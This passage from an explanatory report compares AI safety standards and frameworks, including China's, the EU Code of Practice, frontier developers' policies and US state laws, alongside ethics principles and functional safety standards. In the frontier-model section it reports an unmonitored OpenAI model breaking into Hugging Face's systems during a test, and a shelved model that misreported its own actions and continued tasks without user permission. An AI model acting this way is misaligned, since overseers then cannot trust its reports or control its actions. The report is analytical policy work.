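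Companies find some of China's recommended standards hard to ignore. A provider must pass a safety assessment before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, and officials have based that assessment on TC260's requirements for generative AI. The committee issued these requirements as a technical document in 2024 and then as a recommended standard, GB/T 45654-2025. To pass under the 2024 document, a model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions, refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and refuse no more than 5% of those it should answer.

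ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework lack thresholds of this kind, but many of China's measure something other countries would not call safety. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and the 31 risks in the 2024 document include discrimination and invasions of privacy as well as content that undermines state power or the socialist system. A high score could mean that a model is good at protecting users, good at political censorship, or both.

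### Britain, Japan, Singapore and South Korea

Britain's main document is a 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It sets out five principles, including safety and fairness, for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. The principles have no legal force, so regulators can act against an unsafe AI product only under their existing powers. Britain's voluntary code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI, published in January 2025, is more specific and became the basis for a standard from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body.

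Japan's voluntary *AI Guidelines for Business*, which METI and the communications ministry published in 2024, give separate advice to developers, providers and business users of AI. A 2025 law on promoting AI calls for companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights, but it contains no fines. Japan's AI Safety Institute hosts a Japanese translation of NIST's framework, and the Japanese and US governments have published crosswalks between their documents.

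Singapore has published its *Model AI Governance Framework* in several versions since 2019, including one for generative AI in 2024 and one for agents in January 2026. All are voluntary. The version for agents advises companies to limit an agent's access to tools and data from the start and to decide which actions need human approval. Singapore also offers AI Verify, a free toolkit that companies can use to test models for properties such as fairness and robustness. They can show customers the report, but the toolkit does not set a pass mark.

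South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when a product or service uses generative AI and label its output. Providers of "high-impact" systems, in areas such as health care and hiring, must manage risks, arrange human oversight and keep records. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power have additional safety duties. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. An order to correct a violation may matter more to a large company than the fine.

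### Authors, legal force and checks

| Document | Who writes it | Does it bind? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework (US) | A government agency, after public comment | No | The organisation itself |
| GB 45438-2025 (China) | TC260, with regulators | Yes | Regulators; online platforms must also check uploads for labels |
| GB/T 45654-2025 (China) | TC260 | Not formally, but officials use it before launch | The provider or a testing firm, then the regulator |
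| 2023 white paper (UK) | Government | No | Existing regulators, under their own laws |
| *AI Guidelines for Business* (Japan) | Two ministries | No | The organisation itself |
| *Model AI Governance Framework* (Singapore) | Government agencies | No | The organisation itself, with optional testing tools |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | Parliament, with details from the science ministry | Yes | The science ministry |

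A voluntary document can be more exact than a binding one. South Korea's act imposes general duties, while China's recommended standard was developed from a document with numerical pass marks. For a company, the most important difference may be when outsiders review its product. In China, a regulator reviews a public chatbot before launch, and in South Korea, the ministry can investigate afterwards. A company that follows the American, Japanese or Singaporean framework may never have an outside review unless a customer asks for one.

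Governments can also change these documents more easily than an international committee can change a standard. ISO and IEC would need months of ballots to change a term, but NIST had to adopt a new one as soon as the president signed an order. This speed is useful when the technology changes, as with Singapore's quick move from chatbots to agents. But a company that builds its safety programme around a national framework may have to revise the programme after an election.

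## Safety rules for the most capable general-purpose models

The most capable general-purpose models are covered by many safety rules but few formal standards. This is probably because the models have no single stated use, the tests for their dangers are only a few years old, and a handful of companies hold most of the evidence. As of October 2026, the European Commission had requested no harmonised standards for these models and had pointed developers to its Code of Practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. Article 55 of the AI Act lets developers of the most capable models rely on the Code until a harmonised standard is published.

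### The EU Code of Practice

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter. They took nine months, according to their statement in *AI Act Documents*, and finished in July 2025. The chapter covers only models with "systemic risk". AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) gives the current threshold as 10^25 computing operations in training. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, but Meta refused.

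Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a process that a developer must complete before releasing a model:

1. **Identify risks.** The developer looks for any large-scale risk the model could create. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.
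2. **Set tiers.** For each of these risks, it defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and the safeguards each level needs.
3. **Evaluate.** It tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and adds a safety margin in case the tests missed something.
4. **Mitigate.** If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.
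5. **Report.** It sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

Suppose a developer's second tier for biology covers models that can help a novice make a known pathogen. If tests suggest that a new model may have reached this tier, the developer might filter dangerous questions, limit access to vetted users and test whether people can get around the filters. The developer can release the model only if, after taking these steps, it judges the risk acceptable.

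After release, the developer must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure involving its model within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five and a death within ten. It must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The developer decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET argues that setting the tiers in advance stops a company from adjusting its tolerance just before a release. This protects only partially, because a company can still revise its framework, though it must record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days.

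Following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act, and the AI Office depends heavily on what companies tell it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. He also describes an open letter in which three non-profits, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, urge the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about evaluation results and computing power.

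### Three developers' frameworks

Companies had begun writing such rules before the Code existed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with such a framework. The three best-known frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

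| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| What triggers action | Capability thresholds, and regular reports on overall risk | "High" capability requires safeguards before release; "Critical" also requires them during development | Set levels of dangerous capability |
| Who decides | Company leaders, including a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee oversees them | An internal Launch Review forum approves model releases |
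| Can the company change the rule? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic has made the largest change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. In February 2026 it dropped this unilateral promise, reasoning that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Its safety policy now relies more on published risk reports, a safety roadmap and, in some cases, external review. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy voluntary and says the changes make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Five versions of the policy took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

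OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk.

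OpenAI announced the rewrite of its safety rules after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, and after it found that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires closer monitoring when it trains its most capable models, which adds about 20% to the computing needed. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed Astra's Critical rating, the company's first.

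Google DeepMind's April update strengthened security against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says the new version is an improvement, but that its governance section is "thin" and still relies on internal judgement. Google DeepMind says it involves outside parties "where required or appropriate".

### California and New York

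California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. A developer is "large" if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

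SB 53 leaves companies to set their own safety thresholds. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Until the company changes a rule in its framework, breaking that rule can violate state law. The framework must also explain how the company takes account of national and international standards, so companies could use their existing frameworks to adopt a future standard for frontier models.

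New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to resemble California's law, and it will also require large developers to publish and follow a framework. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A December 2025 executive order directs the US Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so either act could face a lawsuit.

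In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of California's law and the EU Code. OpenAI says this framework covers baseline legal requirements, while its earlier Preparedness Framework can go further.

The Code has already affected which risks OpenAI covers. In 2025 the company stopped testing for persuasion under its Preparedness Framework and chose to handle it through terms of service and monitoring. OpenAI's 2026 document includes harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four compulsory risks. But the company describes its approach as "exploratory" and sets out no manipulation tiers in that document, although the Code calls for measurable ones. The fuller version for the AI Office may contain them.

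### The unpublished federal framework

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the US government could test leading models for up to 30 days before release. CBS News reported that the White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

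The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for more than two weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell which tests the government runs or what happens to a model that fails them.

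### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026), the model did worse than its predecessor on two important tests. It did not always accurately report what it had done, and sometimes carried on with a task without the user's permission, even trying to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

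*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the shelved model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain said the company wanted development to be safe both internally and when it released models to users.

The decision is evidence that a company's internal rules can stop a commercially valuable product. It is weaker evidence that published frameworks can do the same, since neither of OpenAI's appears to set a pass mark for these two tests. Outsiders therefore could not check how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard to its next model. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product.

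### METR reviews Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, because safety work might not keep pace. In November 2026, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up this research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research.

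Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central point. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

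METR's finding shows why outside review is important to a policy that relies on risk reports. A company can follow every step of its reporting procedure and still reach a risk estimate that a well-informed outsider considers too low. The finding does not show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone.

### Is a company framework a standard?

Company frameworks do well on only one of the four obvious tests, public access, since anyone can read them for free, unlike most ISO standards. But the GPT-6.1 Astra case suggests that the published text can leave out the criteria used to decide whether to release a model.

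The companies' frameworks are not consensus standards, because each company approves its own. The twelve policies METR compared do share many features, which could give a standards committee a starting point.

The rules also change often. Anthropic's policy went through five versions in under five months, while the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 have stayed the same since 2023. Frequent revision may be sensible when models improve this quickly, but anyone who refers to the policy in a contract has to specify the version, as with the NIST framework.

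External assessment of AI models is growing, but mostly on terms the companies set. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire assess the company's models and safeguards. The pilot has procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. No accreditation body supervises these assessors, and there is no agreed method to compare their work against.

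A company framework is not a standard, even when a law such as SB 53 makes the company follow it, because it was not developed by consensus. The EU Code comes closer, since independent experts drafted it and the same text applies to every signatory, but no standards body approved it and each developer sets its own risk tiers.

### Should formal standards come now?

A shared standard would make companies easier to compare. "Critical" at OpenAI and a critical capability level at Google DeepMind can refer to different abilities, so readers cannot assume that two models with similar ratings are equally dangerous. A standard would also make it harder for one company to lower its requirements because a rival had done so. OpenAI supports part of this case. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments to establish "consensus safeguards today" and strengthen them as capabilities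 change. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

The main objection to an international standard is that evaluation methods change too fast. OpenAI concluded that its own framework, which dated mostly from 2023, no longer fitted its models, but it could rewrite that framework itself. An international standard that took four years to develop, as ISO/IEC 42001 did, might require tests that every new model passed easily. Companies could meet the standard while missing newer dangers. Test results are also hard to interpret. OpenAI treats a single measurement of a model's abilities as a minimum, because better tools or prompting may later reveal more.

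The objection is convincing for capability thresholds and particular tests, but much less so for the information a developer should report: which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were on, how hard the testers tried to draw out dangerous abilities, who paid the testers and what the developer redacted. This information will probably still matter when today's tests are obsolete. A committee could standardise how developers report it first, perhaps in a technical specification, which ISO and IEC can publish faster than a full standard. The thresholds could stay in documents like the Code, which regulators can revise more quickly.

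## How ethical principles differ from safety requirements

Each frontier developer's framework names a few specific dangers. The best-known ethical frameworks for AI are much broader, and governments agreed on two of them through international organisations.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains the five OECD AI Principles: well-being and sustainable growth; human rights, including fairness and privacy; transparency; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Ministers revised the text in May 2024. Among other changes, they added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. The OECD calls the document the first intergovernmental standard on AI, but it uses "standard" more loosely than ISO does. The Recommendation is a political commitment with no legal force.

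All 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) on 23 November 2021, according to AlgorithmWatch's *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021). The recommendation sets out four values and ten principles for states to apply voluntarily. UNESCO opposes using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring, and holds that people should not, as a rule, hand life-and-death decisions to AI. It accepts that its principles can conflict and leaves each conflict to be assessed case by case.

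### What the surveys found

*Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) reviews 84 AI ethics guidelines, found through websites that list them, Google searches and the reference lists of documents already found. The researchers tagged passages about ethics and grouped the tags into 11 principles.

No principle appeared in every document. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). Safety has no count of its own because the researchers grouped it with security and other terms under avoiding harm. In the documents, "harm" mostly meant discrimination, loss of privacy or bodily injury.

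The documents also agreed less than these numbers suggest. Some called for larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, for instance, while others called for people to have more control over their data, and a developer could struggle to do both.

*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 200 documents from 37 countries, drawn from two existing collections and a web search, and identified 17 principles. About 98% of the documents offered non-binding guidance, and only 2% included practical tools, such as self-assessment questionnaires or software for reducing bias. Only four of the guidelines compared in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a smaller study, mentioned certifying AI products.

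Both large surveys lean towards rich countries. Jobin and colleagues found no document from an African or South American country, and Corrêa and colleagues found one from Africa. Almost two-thirds of the 200 documents in Corrêa and colleagues' survey date from 2017 to 2019, so it mostly describes what organisations wrote before chatbots were in wide use.

### Six points of comparison

The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 is a good comparison for the OECD Principles because both use the word "unreasonable". The OECD says AI systems should not pose unreasonable safety risks, and ISO 26262 aims for the absence of unreasonable risk from faults in a vehicle's electronics.

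| | OECD and UNESCO | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is addressed? | Governments first, then everyone who develops or uses AI | Companies that develop electronic systems for road vehicles |
| What harm counts? | Injury, bias, loss of privacy, and damage to rights, society or the environment | Injury or damage to people's health |
| Is there a threshold? | No | Yes: a safety integrity level for each hazard, with numerical targets for some hardware failures |
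| What evidence is required? | None for a particular system, though both encourage records and assessments | A safety case with analyses and test results |
| Who checks? | An OECD committee reviews how governments apply the Principles; nobody has to check a product | Reviewers, who need more independence for more dangerous functions; customers may also audit |
| What follows a failure? | Criticism, at most | The developer must fix the fault; a customer may reject the part |

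In *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, the OECD explains that existing laws, such as those on consumer protection, already identify unreasonable safety risks. Governments must decide how far those laws apply to AI. ISO 26262 also bases its definition of unreasonable risk on a moral judgement, referring to "valid societal moral concepts". But the standard turns that judgement into a rating method, so two engineers who assess the same brake fault should reach similar answers.

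The OECD's principles reasonably leave out test methods, since they are written for dozens of governments and cover every kind of AI. The OECD asks governments to promote technical standards that would include them.

### From "AI should be safe" to a test

Engineers designing automatic braking for a delivery van, for example, would have to make at least six choices to turn the principle into a requirement, and each choice would leave something out.

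| Choice | Answer for the van | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Which use? | City streets at up to 30 km/h, day and night | Motorways and snow |
| Which harm? | Injury to people on foot | The privacy of people the cameras film |
| Which failure? | Not detecting a person in the van's path in time to stop | Braking for no reason, which could injure a cyclist behind |
| How early? | At least 15 metres away | People who step out closer than that |
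| How many misses? | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters | The person in that one encounter |
| How much proof? | 95% confidence from track tests | Situations the testers did not think of |

Part of the fourth choice is a matter of physics. At 30 km/h, the van travels 8.3 metres a second. If the system takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the van travels 4.2 metres before braking and 5.8 metres while braking. It needs 10 metres to stop, so detection at 15 metres leaves a margin of 5 metres.

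The engineers can calculate how many tests they need. If the detector missed 1 person in 1,000, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent tests would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at about 3,000 tests. The final requirement could therefore read: "The system shall detect a person in the van's path from at least 15 metres away, with a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, shown by 3,000 independent track tests without a miss."

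Whether 1 in 1,000 is acceptable is a judgement about how much danger pedestrians should bear for the sake of deliveries, which neither physics nor statistics can settle. Someone could reject that number while fully agreeing that AI should be safe. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues more generally that broad agreement on an ethical principle does not justify the requirements people derive from it, so each step needs its own justification.

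Many tests of AI models skip some of these steps. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 sets of safety tests and found that 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished harms by severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the distinction.

### A detector that misses children

The van could pass its test even if its detector were much worse at seeing children. If 5% of the 3,000 encounters involved children, there would be only 150 of them. Even if the detector missed no children in those encounters, that would show only that it probably misses fewer than 1 child in 50.

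Researchers have found this weakness in real detectors. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four collections of street images, using more than 20,000 age labels. The detectors missed a larger share of children than of adults, by an average of 20.14% (apparently percentage points). Differences by gender and skin tone were small overall, although the detectors missed more women than men at night. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that all 24 of the best-performing methods it tested missed children more often than adults. It suggested that this was because children are smaller, move less predictably and appear less often in the training images.

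These were research detectors working from camera images. A car on sale may also have radar or other sensors, so the figures are not crash rates.

The gap in detection rates between children and adults is both unfair and hazardous, but fairness and safety tests can give different results. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, treats a group's success rate as suspect if it is below 80% of the best-performing group's. A detector that found 99% of adults and 90% of children would pass, because 90 divided by 99 is 91%, yet it would miss children ten times as often as adults. A detector that missed 10% of both groups would have no gap between them but would still be dangerous.

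Fairness and safety tests also treat causes differently. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) examines whether differences in detection between groups of pedestrians remain after allowing for their size in the image, which helps to show whether a detector is biased or just bad at seeing small figures. For a safety engineer, a missed child is a hazard in either case. The simplest solution is to set a maximum miss rate for each group, which would limit both the hazard and the unfairness.

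### A credit score that rejects the wrong people

A person wrongly refused a loan by a credit-scoring model can lose a home or a business. ISO 26262 would not count this loss as harm, because it defines harm as physical injury or damage to health. The OECD Principles cover it by calling for fairness and for giving people enough information to challenge a decision that harms them. The EU AI Act also treats credit scoring as high-risk.

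Engineers could still use the safety method by defining the harm, measuring how often it happens and setting a limit, but deciding what to measure is difficult. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 800 in group A would repay but only 500 in group B would. In both groups, a model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | Approved and repay | Approved and default | Default rate among those approved |
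|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 640 | 40 | 6% |
| Group B | 400 | 100 | 20% |

The model is fair in that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in each group, as do people who would default, but unfair in that approved applicants from group B default more often than those from group A. To bring group B's default rate down to group A's while still approving the same 400 good payers, the lender could approve only 25 of group B's 500 likely defaulters, or 5%, compared with 20% in group A. Unless the model became better at distinguishing good payers from likely defaulters in group B, the lender would probably have to reject more of that group's good payers too. Because the groups' repayment rates differ, no realistic model can equalise all three figures: the approval rate of good payers, the approval rate of likely defaulters and the default rate among those approved. A standard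 with a fairness threshold would have to specify which of them to equalise.

Lenders can often reverse credit decisions, so an appeal can protect a rejected applicant in a way that it cannot protect a pedestrian injured because of a braking decision.

### A chatbot and a person at risk of suicide

The possible harm here is death, which would count as harm under any safety standard. But the chatbot may be working as designed, and the harm depends on what a person does after the conversation. A standard limited to malfunctions would not cover it. The OECD's safety principle is broad enough to do so because it includes foreseeable use and misuse.

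A common test measures how often a model refuses requests about self-harm. Yu and colleagues combined one such result, a 97.8% refusal rate for the older model Claude 3 Haiku, with an estimate that about 5 in 10,000 real queries concern self-harm. At those rates, roughly 1 query in 100,000 would be a self-harm request that the model does not refuse. That would be about 1,000 requests a day on a service handling 100 million daily queries.

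Even this estimate may measure the wrong thing. A chatbot should refuse to describe a method, but a refusal alone could leave someone in distress more isolated. A better requirement might be that, in test conversations that clinicians have written and judged, the chatbot never gives harmful instructions and always offers a way to reach human help. Some of these conversations should be long, since a safeguard that works in the first reply may fail in the hundredth.

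If the company alerts someone when a user seems to be in danger, it could save a life, but it could also breach the user's privacy and discourage others from speaking openly. Testing cannot settle whether the company should do this, so the company or a regulator has to decide which concern matters more before anyone can write the requirement.

### Mittelstadt's four premises

Mittelstadt compares AI with medicine, whose four classic ethical principles resemble those in many AI guidelines. He argues that principles work in medicine because the field has four supports that AI development lacks.

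Doctors and patients both want the patient to get well, and doctors have a duty to put patients' interests first, whereas AI companies' main duty is to their shareholders. Hospitals and drug companies face commercial pressure too, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation limits what they can sacrifice for profit. Carmakers are a better comparison because they also answer to shareholders, and standards and liability law protect pedestrians without assuming that carmakers share their aims. AI may therefore need outside rules more than it needs a profession modelled on medicine.

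**Professional history.** Medicine developed its codes over centuries, often after scandals. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, followed Nazi experiments on prisoners. AI developers come from many fields and have no comparable tradition, so words like "fairness" can hide serious disagreement. The credit example supports this premise. *From What to How* (2019) accepts that the consensus on principles is fragile but argues that working together to design AI would be harder without that consensus. Both claims can be true, because a shared vocabulary helps people find out where they disagree.

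**Proven methods.** Hospitals have ethics committees and past cases to help them apply principles. Mittelstadt says AI has no proven equivalent, and that methods for designing with values in mind are mostly "procedural, not functional". These methods bring values into the discussion, but it is hard to tell from them how far the finished product reflects those values. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that, until formal standards exist, companies audit their systems against their own principles before release. This gives auditors something to check, although the company still chooses both the principles and the auditors. The van example suggests that the claim that AI lacks proven methods is weaker for physical injury, where engineers already have methods, than for contested values.

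**Accountability.** Most software engineers need no licence, so they can't lose the right to practise for negligence as doctors can. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the code of ethics of the ACM, a computing association, had little effect on engineers' everyday decisions. He also cites a review that found codes reduce unethical behaviour only when organisations enforce them and make them part of their culture. This premise is now his most dated, because there was no general AI law when he wrote, and the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 now both carry penalties. But the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so it is too early to say how well they work.

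He concludes only that principles cannot guarantee ethical AI by themselves. Most of the replies add laws, audits or standards to the principles, so they support his conclusion more than they refute it. He recommends similar additions, including independent audits and licences for developers of high-risk systems. One weakness is that he tests principles against a very high bar, a guarantee. Medicine's codes have not prevented all negligence, as he acknowledges, and a safety standard could not guarantee a safe product either.

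### What safety standards leave out

Critics of safety standards complain that they are precise but cover too few harms. ISO and IEC's guide for committees writing safety standards defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. This definition covers humiliation, surveillance and unfair treatment only if they also damage someone's health.

Ethical principles differ most clearly from safety requirements when a system works perfectly. A camera network that identifies everyone at a protest becomes more threatening as it becomes more accurate, even though an engineer would find fewer malfunctions. UNESCO objects to mass surveillance itself, so better accuracy would not resolve its objection.

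Rights are also hard to assess by probability and severity. An engineer can accept a small remaining risk if the benefits are large enough. But UNESCO says that any limit on human rights must have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. Under that test, a benefit to most people does not automatically justify a serious wrong to a few.

Defenders of the narrow definition can argue that it makes safety standards testable, that other laws protect rights, and that a committee of engineers has no mandate to decide what surveillance a country should allow. The last point is a good argument for leaving bans to legislators, but it is less convincing for harms that engineers can measure, such as discrimination, which the draft European risk standard, EN 18228, already covers.

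### IEEE 7000 and other bridges

IEEE 7000 is the best-known attempt to turn values into engineering requirements. A lender using it for a credit-scoring model might work as follows:

1. It describes how it will use the model and whom the model could affect, including rejected applicants.
2. It asks those people what matters to them, and considers the model's consequences, the lender's duties and the effect on people's character. Rejected applicants might say they want to know why they were turned down.
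3. It ranks the values, and senior managers commit to the result.
4. It turns each value into requirements. "Respect for applicants" might become "The system shall give each rejected applicant the three main reasons within one day."
5. It looks for ways the design could fail to meet those requirements, changes the design and records how each requirement traces back to a value.

This process could uncover harms that a list of malfunctions would miss. But the lender decides whose views carry the most weight and how good an explanation must be, so two lenders could follow IEEE 7000 properly and treat applicants quite differently. Mittelstadt criticized procedural methods two years before the standard appeared, and his criticism largely applies to it.

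Another way to connect ethical principles to safety requirements is to start from existing safety practice. *Applying ethics to AI in the workplace* describes a scorecard that brings Australia's AI ethics principles into workplace health and safety, where employers are already used to assessing risks.

The auditing firm Eticas has graded an AI model on one rights harm, the leaking of personal data. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) applies the firm's method to published test results for an early version of GPT-4. Testers had put email addresses into the model's input and checked whether it would reveal them. It revealed none when simply asked, 51% after seeing one example of a model disclosing such data, and 84% after three. Eticas gave the model an E, the firm's lowest grade, because its method counts the worst result instead of the average.

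Eticas's thresholds include a moral judgement. The firm gives its highest severity rating when a model reveals 60% of the personal data in its input, but sets the threshold at 30% for data the model memorised in training. It reasons that people who type in personal data have some awareness of the exposure, while people whose data ended up in the training set have none. Because these thresholds are public, others can dispute them. Eticas keeps its thresholds for most other risks private, so outsiders cannot check those grades in the same way.

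## Safety standards for industrial machines, vehicles and aircraft

Engineers had safety standards for machines long before machine learning. Most of these standards deal with functional safety, the part of a system's safety that depends on its control functions working correctly. A sensor that stops a press when a hand comes near is an example of functional safety, but a fixed metal guard around the press is not, because it works without any controls.

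The basic standard is IEC 61508, which covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry. The current edition dates from 2010. Committees for particular industries have adapted it. *AI at work* (2021) names IEC 62061 for machinery and IEC 61511 for the process industry. ISO 26262, for road vehicles, is also adapted from IEC 61508.

### From a hazard to an integrity level

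Engineers first use a hazard analysis to determine what a safety function has to do. In an example from IEC (2022), a pressure vessel could rupture, so a valve must open within 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. Engineers then use a risk assessment to determine how reliable the function has to be.

Suppose that without the valve, ruptures would kill a worker about once in 10 years, and that the tolerable rate is one death in 1,500 years. The valve has to reduce the risk by a factor of 150, so it may fail at most once in every 150 times it is needed.

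IEC 61508 puts safety measures in the same order as Article 9 of the EU AI Act. Engineers should first try to design the hazard out, for instance by running the process at a lower pressure, before they rely on a safety valve.

IEC 61508 groups reliability targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The table's middle column applies to functions needed no more than once a year, like the valve, and the last column applies to those needed more often or all the time, like the speed control on a robot.

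| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Chance of a dangerous failure in each hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The valve, at 1 in 150, needs SIL 2. The level applies to the whole function, from the pressure sensor through the controller to the valve, so a very reliable sensor cannot make up for a valve that sticks.

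### Thirty million hours without a failure

A function that works continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours to reach SIL 3. Testing could in principle show this. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−*λn*). That chance falls to 5% when *λn* is about 3. After *n* hours without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*. (The same arithmetic gave the delivery van its 3,000 track tests.)

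A bound of 1 in 10 million requires *n* to be 30 million hours. Running day and night, one machine would need about 3,400 years to reach that total, and 1,000 machines would need almost three and a half years. A single dangerous failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours.

The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- The failure rate stays constant, so parts do not wear out.
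- Failures are independent. A thousand machines with the same software bug may all fail on the same day.
- The test conditions match real use, including rare situations.
- Someone notices every dangerous failure.
- Nobody changes the system. After a software update, the old hours may no longer count.

The RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they cause deaths no more often than American drivers do.

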